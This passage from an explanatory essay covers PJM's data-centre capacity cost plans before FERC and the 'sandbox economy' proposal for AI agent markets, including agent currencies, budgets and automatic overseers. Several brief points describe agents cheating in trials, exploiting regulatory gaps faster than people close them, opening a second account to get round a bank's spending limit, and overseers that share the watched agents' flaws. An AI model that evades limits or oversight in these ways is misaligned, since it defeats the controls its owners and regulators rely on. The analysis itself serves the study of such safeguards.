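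PJM had planned to take offers from 30 September, but the day before, FERC accepted the plan only in part and suspended it for five months. PJM would have divided the cost among areas and then among all the electricity retailers in each, which FERC said "may be unjust and unreasonable". Maryland's consumer advocate had estimated that households in one part of the state could pay up to $10.63 a month for the new supply, and those in another 39 cents, although hardly any of the data centres are in Maryland. Phillips, in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, reports that PJM filed a new version on 29 October. It divides the cost according to how much large customers' demand is forecast to grow between the summer of 2026 and 2028/29, and PJM proposes to start buying on 1 March 2027. Because the new method still relies on a forecast, an area could pay for power that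 nobody there uses if its planned data centres never open.

The purchase covers only the shortfall and would leave data centres in the main auction. WVTF's *The Mid-Atlantic's electric grid operator is taking steps* reports that a second PJM proposal would keep new large customers out of that auction unless they had built or paid for their own supply. PJM could cut off those without it in an emergency. The proposal would weaken the link when it matters most, at peak demand. It works less well if a data centre can meet the requirement by signing a contract with an existing power station, because that station's capacity is then unavailable to others.

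On 16 November PJM also asked FERC to approve a faster process that studies large customers' connections together with those of new power stations. The filing includes a transmission service without guaranteed delivery, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The main auction was due in December with data centres still in its forecast. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reported on 19 November that the independent market monitor and state consumer advocates had urged PJM to delay the auction until it removed data centres from the forecast. By 30 November consumer advocates had asked FERC to stop the auction, according to *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns* (Monterose, 2026).

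Even a complete separation of capacity would leave other links. Data centres would still buy energy in the same wholesale market and use the same power lines, and in PJM energy has recently added more to wholesale costs than capacity has. PJM has no authority to bill individual data centres, so each state has to make sure that they, and not their neighbours, pay the charge.

### The sandbox economy

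For AI agents, the fullest proposal is *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. They use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside economy, and the reverse. A sandbox can be built on purpose or develop by accident as companies adopt agents. They expect an accidental and highly permeable one unless something changes. AI agents would then simply be taking part in the ordinary economy, and a crash among them could spread to everybody else.

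A completely sealed sandbox would be useless. An agent that books a holiday, for example, has to pay a real hotel in ordinary money.

A partial seal also protects less as more business passes through it. Suppose a breakdown destroys a tenth of the value agents handle. If they handle 1 per cent of the economy, the loss is 0.1 per cent of output, and if they handle 30 per cent, it is 3 per cent. By Baqaee and Farhi's reasoning, the larger loss would exceed 3 per cent if nobody else could quickly take over the agents' work.

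No single company or government controls how permeable the sandbox is. Each company gains by letting its agents deal freely with the outside, while the risk of a crash falls on everyone, so each has a reason to leave its part open. If 99 platforms restrict such dealings and one does not, owners can move their agents to that one. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem, so they think an insulated sandbox would need deliberate coordination.

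### Separate money and budgets for AI agents

One suggestion is a currency that only agents use, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. In the earlier example, agents that each stayed within budget sent $50 million of orders for one product in an afternoon. If they held credits instead, and the exchange office converted at most $1 million a day, the same demand would take at least 50 days to arrive, and sellers would have time to find more supply.

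The delay also holds up harmless purchases. A daily limit encourages a rush, because owners who fear that the office will close want to convert before others do. Owners could also bypass the office by selling credits to one another privately for dollars.

Giving agents their own currency does not separate the resources they use from the rest of the economy. Agents run on the same chips and electricity as everything else, so a boom in their market could still raise the price of memory for a laptop maker, even if their currency were perfectly sealed. Tomašev and colleagues consider tying agents' currencies to computing power, which might help share it fairly but would make this link more direct. They also describe the loss of human jobs to agents as perhaps the most serious risk of a permeable sandbox, and controls on currency exchange do little to prevent it.

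Budgets could limit how large any owner becomes inside the sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction in which everyone starts with equal purchasing power. Each user would receive the same number of credits, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. A more capable agent could still get more for the same credits. One person could also pose as many users, so the system would need proof that each account belongs to a different person. Some existing systems provide this by scanning irises, which many users may not accept.

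Tomašev and colleagues also want automatic overseers that can freeze an agent or hold up a payment, and pass only the hardest cases to people. This resembles the exchange's five-second pause, except that software would have to judge which behaviour is suspicious. If the overseer runs on the same model as the agents it watches, it may make the same mistakes.

Tomašev and colleagues propose untested designs and recommend trying them first, for example on a university campus's energy grid. Such a trial could show whether the software works and whether agents cheat, but it would be a poor test of insulation because a campus is too small a part of the economy for any leak to show up outside it.

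### When the large actor can change the limits

All these tools assume that the limit won't change. But a limit gives the actor it binds a reason to get it removed, and that reason is stronger for a larger actor. The limit on the copper trader costs it about $396,000 each time its contracts pay out, so it could profitably spend any smaller amount on getting the limit lifted. Other traders may gain from the limit, but each usually gains too little to pay for defending it.

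Timing also matters, because a limit set after the actor becomes large has to overcome inertia that would have helped preserve an earlier one. Data centres were already large in PJM when the White House and the governors asked for a separate auction, and PJM's latest plan would start buying more than a year after that request. Explaining the Grid's *ANATOMY OF A DELAY* finds that no single factor held the auction up. Existing customers kept paying in the meantime, without anyone having to defeat the plan.

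The exchange's pause was much harder to influence on the day, because the software acted on a threshold that CME Group had set in advance and traders had no time to argue. The exchange could still change the threshold later, so automatic limits protect against pressure during a crisis but not against lobbying between crises.

For AI agents, it also matters who enforces the limit. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the most capable agents could find gaps in regulations faster than people can close them. An instruction not to spend more than $500 works only if the agent follows it. A bank that refuses any payment above $500 enforces the limit whatever the agent does, unless the agent can open a second account. The agent's owner can still ask the bank to raise the limit, and the bank would not want to lose a customer with a million such agents.
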